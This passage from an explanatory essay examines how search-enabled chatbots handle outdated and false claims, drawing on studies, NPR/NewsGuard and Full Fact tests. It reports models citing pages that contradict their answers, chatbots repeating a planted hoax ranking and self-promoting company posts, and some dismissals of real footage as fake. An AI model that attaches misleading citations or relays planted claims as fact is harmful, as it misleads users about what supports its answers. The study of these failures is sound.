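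In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, was given the date 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing PayPal's website. But Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The search was badly chosen because it covered only PayPal's site and included Chriss's name and title, so it would turn up old pages about him as CEO whether or not he had left.

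The researchers first tested Luna with OpenAI's own search tool. They then gave Luna and six configurations of openly available models a fixed list of ten search results for each fact, which always included a page with the current answer. Accuracy in the table covers only plain questions, such as which club Bernardo Silva plays for, and excludes cases where the model declined to answer. The other columns cover all the tasks. All figures are percentages.

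| Model | Correct answers | Cases with no page opened | Answers citing a page that contradicts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own search | 93.5 | 53.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, fixed menu | 91.8 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4 | 13.4 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0 | 64.6 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 89.6 | 56.5 | 6.4 |
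| Qwen3-8B | 85.8 | 76.0 | 9.4 |

When the models had to judge whether a claim was accurate, search with the fixed menu raised their accuracy by 27 to 42 points over memory alone. The remaining errors were more common when a model had read only snippets. With the fixed menu, 6.4 percent of snippet-only answers were outdated, compared with 1.3 percent when the model had opened and cited a page. For sports questions put to the open models, the figures were 20.2 and 2.1 percent.

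These comparisons pool several models, and the weakest, Qwen3-8B, also opened the fewest pages. Part of the difference may therefore come from the models rather than from their reading. Luna's results also suggest that skipping pages isn't always a fault. It skipped them about five times as often with its own search as with the fixed menu, and was slightly more accurate. (The two settings returned different results, so this isn't a clean comparison either.)

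Whether a model should open a page depends on what the snippets already contain. For 90 percent of the financial facts, at least one snippet gave the current figure, and a model could reasonably stop there. Only 8 percent of the drug-label facts appeared in a snippet. In sports, the snippets included the player's new club for 72 percent of the facts and his old club for 70 percent, so they must often have disagreed. A system that responded to reasons would open more pages when the snippets conflicted or didn't answer the question. Walters and colleagues report how often each model opened pages, but not whether it did so because the snippets conflicted or lacked the answer.

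A further experiment tested whether the models erred because they failed to open the right page or because they misjudged the evidence on it. For 50 outdated claims that named an athlete's former club, the model either had to find the right page in the menu or was given the page in the prompt. Gemma wrongly endorsed 14 of the claims when it had to find the page and none when it was given the page. For gpt-oss-20b, the errors fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Most of these two models' mistakes therefore arose before they had read the evidence. Qwen3-8B still endorsed 8 of 49 claims when given the page, down from 16, so it also had trouble weighing the evidence.

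To see what goes wrong at that stage, the researchers gave three models a short fact sheet stating a footballer's old club, followed by his current Wikipedia page. They then scored how strongly each layer of the model favored each club's name. In Qwen3-8B, adding the page about Anthony Gordon raised the late-layer score for Barcelona, his new club, by 15.6 and lowered the score for Newcastle United by 6.0, and the model answered Barcelona. When the models still answered with the old club, the page had raised the new club's score by less and lowered the old club's score by far too little. In Gemma, the old club's score fell by an average of 21.2 in the successful cases and by only 0.5 in the nine failures.

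So the page did affect the model's internal computation, but the model still gave the old answer. This resembles the competition between copying and recall in the experiments on capital cities. However, Walters and colleagues didn't alter the internal activity to check whether it caused the answers. The prompt also named the old club, so memory wasn't the only possible source of that answer.

The models sometimes cited pages that contradicted their answers. When the researchers asked for sources, this happened with only 6 of the 694 citations for current answers, but with 27 of the 33 for outdated ones. A user who saw the link would naturally assume that the page supported the answer. In those 27 cases, the model had a good source but attached it to an answer that must have come from somewhere else.

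### An invented champion

ChatGPT missed a true, widely reported story about Maduro, but early in 2026 it repeated a false one from a single personal website. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he published a post ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a recent contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking as fact. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) adds that the post took 20 minutes to write and that only Claude didn't repeat the ranking. Claude may have judged the page unreliable, or its search may not have found it.

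No model had memorized another champion, so the post didn't contradict anything they had memorized. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, hardly anyone had searched for the subject before, so one page could easily dominate the results. Under these conditions, believing a stranger's website can be reasonable under the odds form of Bayes' rule.

Suppose a journalist has one chance in 10,000 of being the champion of such a contest. A real champion has a 50% chance of posting about it, and one journalist in 10,000 would invent the title. The post then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.0001, or 5,000, which raises the probability that Germain is the champion to about one third. He is by far the most probable champion because so few people would make this up.

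That credence is still too low to justify stating the claim as fact, and the absence of any other report should have lowered it further. If a real championship had an 80 percent chance of being reported in at least one other publication, finding no other report divides the odds by five and lowers the credence to about 0.09. The models needed to take into account who had written the page and that nobody else had mentioned the contest. Even a model that assigned the claim a fairly high probability could have attributed it to Germain's own website, so that readers could judge it for themselves.

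The same method is more troubling when somebody has money to gain. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44 percent of cases, relied on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. These posts are much weaker evidence than his joke. Suppose ten companies are equally likely to make the best accounting software, and each would rank itself first with probability 0.6 if its software were the best and 0.5 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so one company's post should raise the credence in its product from 0.10 to only about 0.12, and a model that repeats the ranking is treating an advertisement as a review.

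Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take Germain's title by publishing a claim that she had won a later contest, but the chatbot continued to name Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages now repeated his claim, including his BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, the system treated an article exposing the hoax as evidence for it. Chen and colleagues' models made a similar mistake with negated sentences. But Germain is guessing, and a search engine might simply have ranked his page above hers.

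### False stories from governments

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, tried to measure how often chatbots repeat false pages. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. The researchers asked the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all of them rejected the premise.

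On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted outright failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The summaries that some search engines place above their links failed more often, although they too debunked most of the stories they covered. Google's summaries usually debunked the story, but Microsoft Bing's usually didn't.

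This comparison favors the search engines, because a results page passes if it has one accurate link among several false ones, even though the user still has to work out which to believe. A chatbot has to make that judgment itself. With only 30 questions, a chatbot that debunked 75 percent of them would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Google objected that the questions were unlike normal use, and that some of the answers NPR had marked as failures gave useful context and links.

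The larger problem is that every story in the test was false. A chatbot that replied "That didn't happen" to any surprising question would have scored perfectly, and ChatGPT gave that reply about Maduro, with a warning about misinformation. To distinguish judgment from general suspicion, the test would need an equal number of questions about surprising events that really happened, which a chatbot that weighed evidence well would confirm while still rejecting the false stories.

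Some answers do suggest that the chatbots considered where a claim came from. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. The source of the numbers is undercutting evidence, and ChatGPT used it correctly by questioning the numbers without claiming to know the true ones.

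Other chatbots handled a similar question badly. NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach the president. DeepSeek cited an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of the population had signed, and Microsoft's Copilot cited a fake news site. NPR's questions were in English, which may explain part of the difference, because the language of a question affects which pages a search returns. A chatbot could weigh its results sensibly in both languages and still give different answers because it had found different pages.

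### Asking before and after a fact check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a longer trial in February 2026. Before publishing each article on a false claim, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. In the first five months, they counted 39 major errors. For example, several models accepted an AI-generated image of a Ryanair cabin window as genuine, and Grok mistook a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

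Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. Professional fact-checkers had thought the claims worth investigating, so they were probably harder than most. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer channels instead of the ordinary chatbots. Google added that the models tested were out of date, and OpenAI added that the prompts had linked to social media posts instead of supplying the images themselves.

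The trial is useful because the reporters asked again after publication. Before the fact check appears, the web may contain little good evidence about a claim, so a confident wrong answer at that point is mainly a failure to weigh thin evidence and report the uncertainty. Once the fact check is online, a system that looks for evidence can find some.

The new evidence sometimes led models to correct their answers. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair image corrected itself, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they changed their answers about other images. But two Gemini models still got a fake picture of the Earth from the Artemis II space mission wrong after Full Fact had debunked it. The published results don't show whether these models failed to find the article or found it and discounted it.

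New evidence could also correct one belief while making a related one less accurate. Grok had attributed an invented remark about the UK to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check appeared, it withdrew that claim but then denied that Mamdani was the mayor. The trial also included errors of excessive doubt, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissing real footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.
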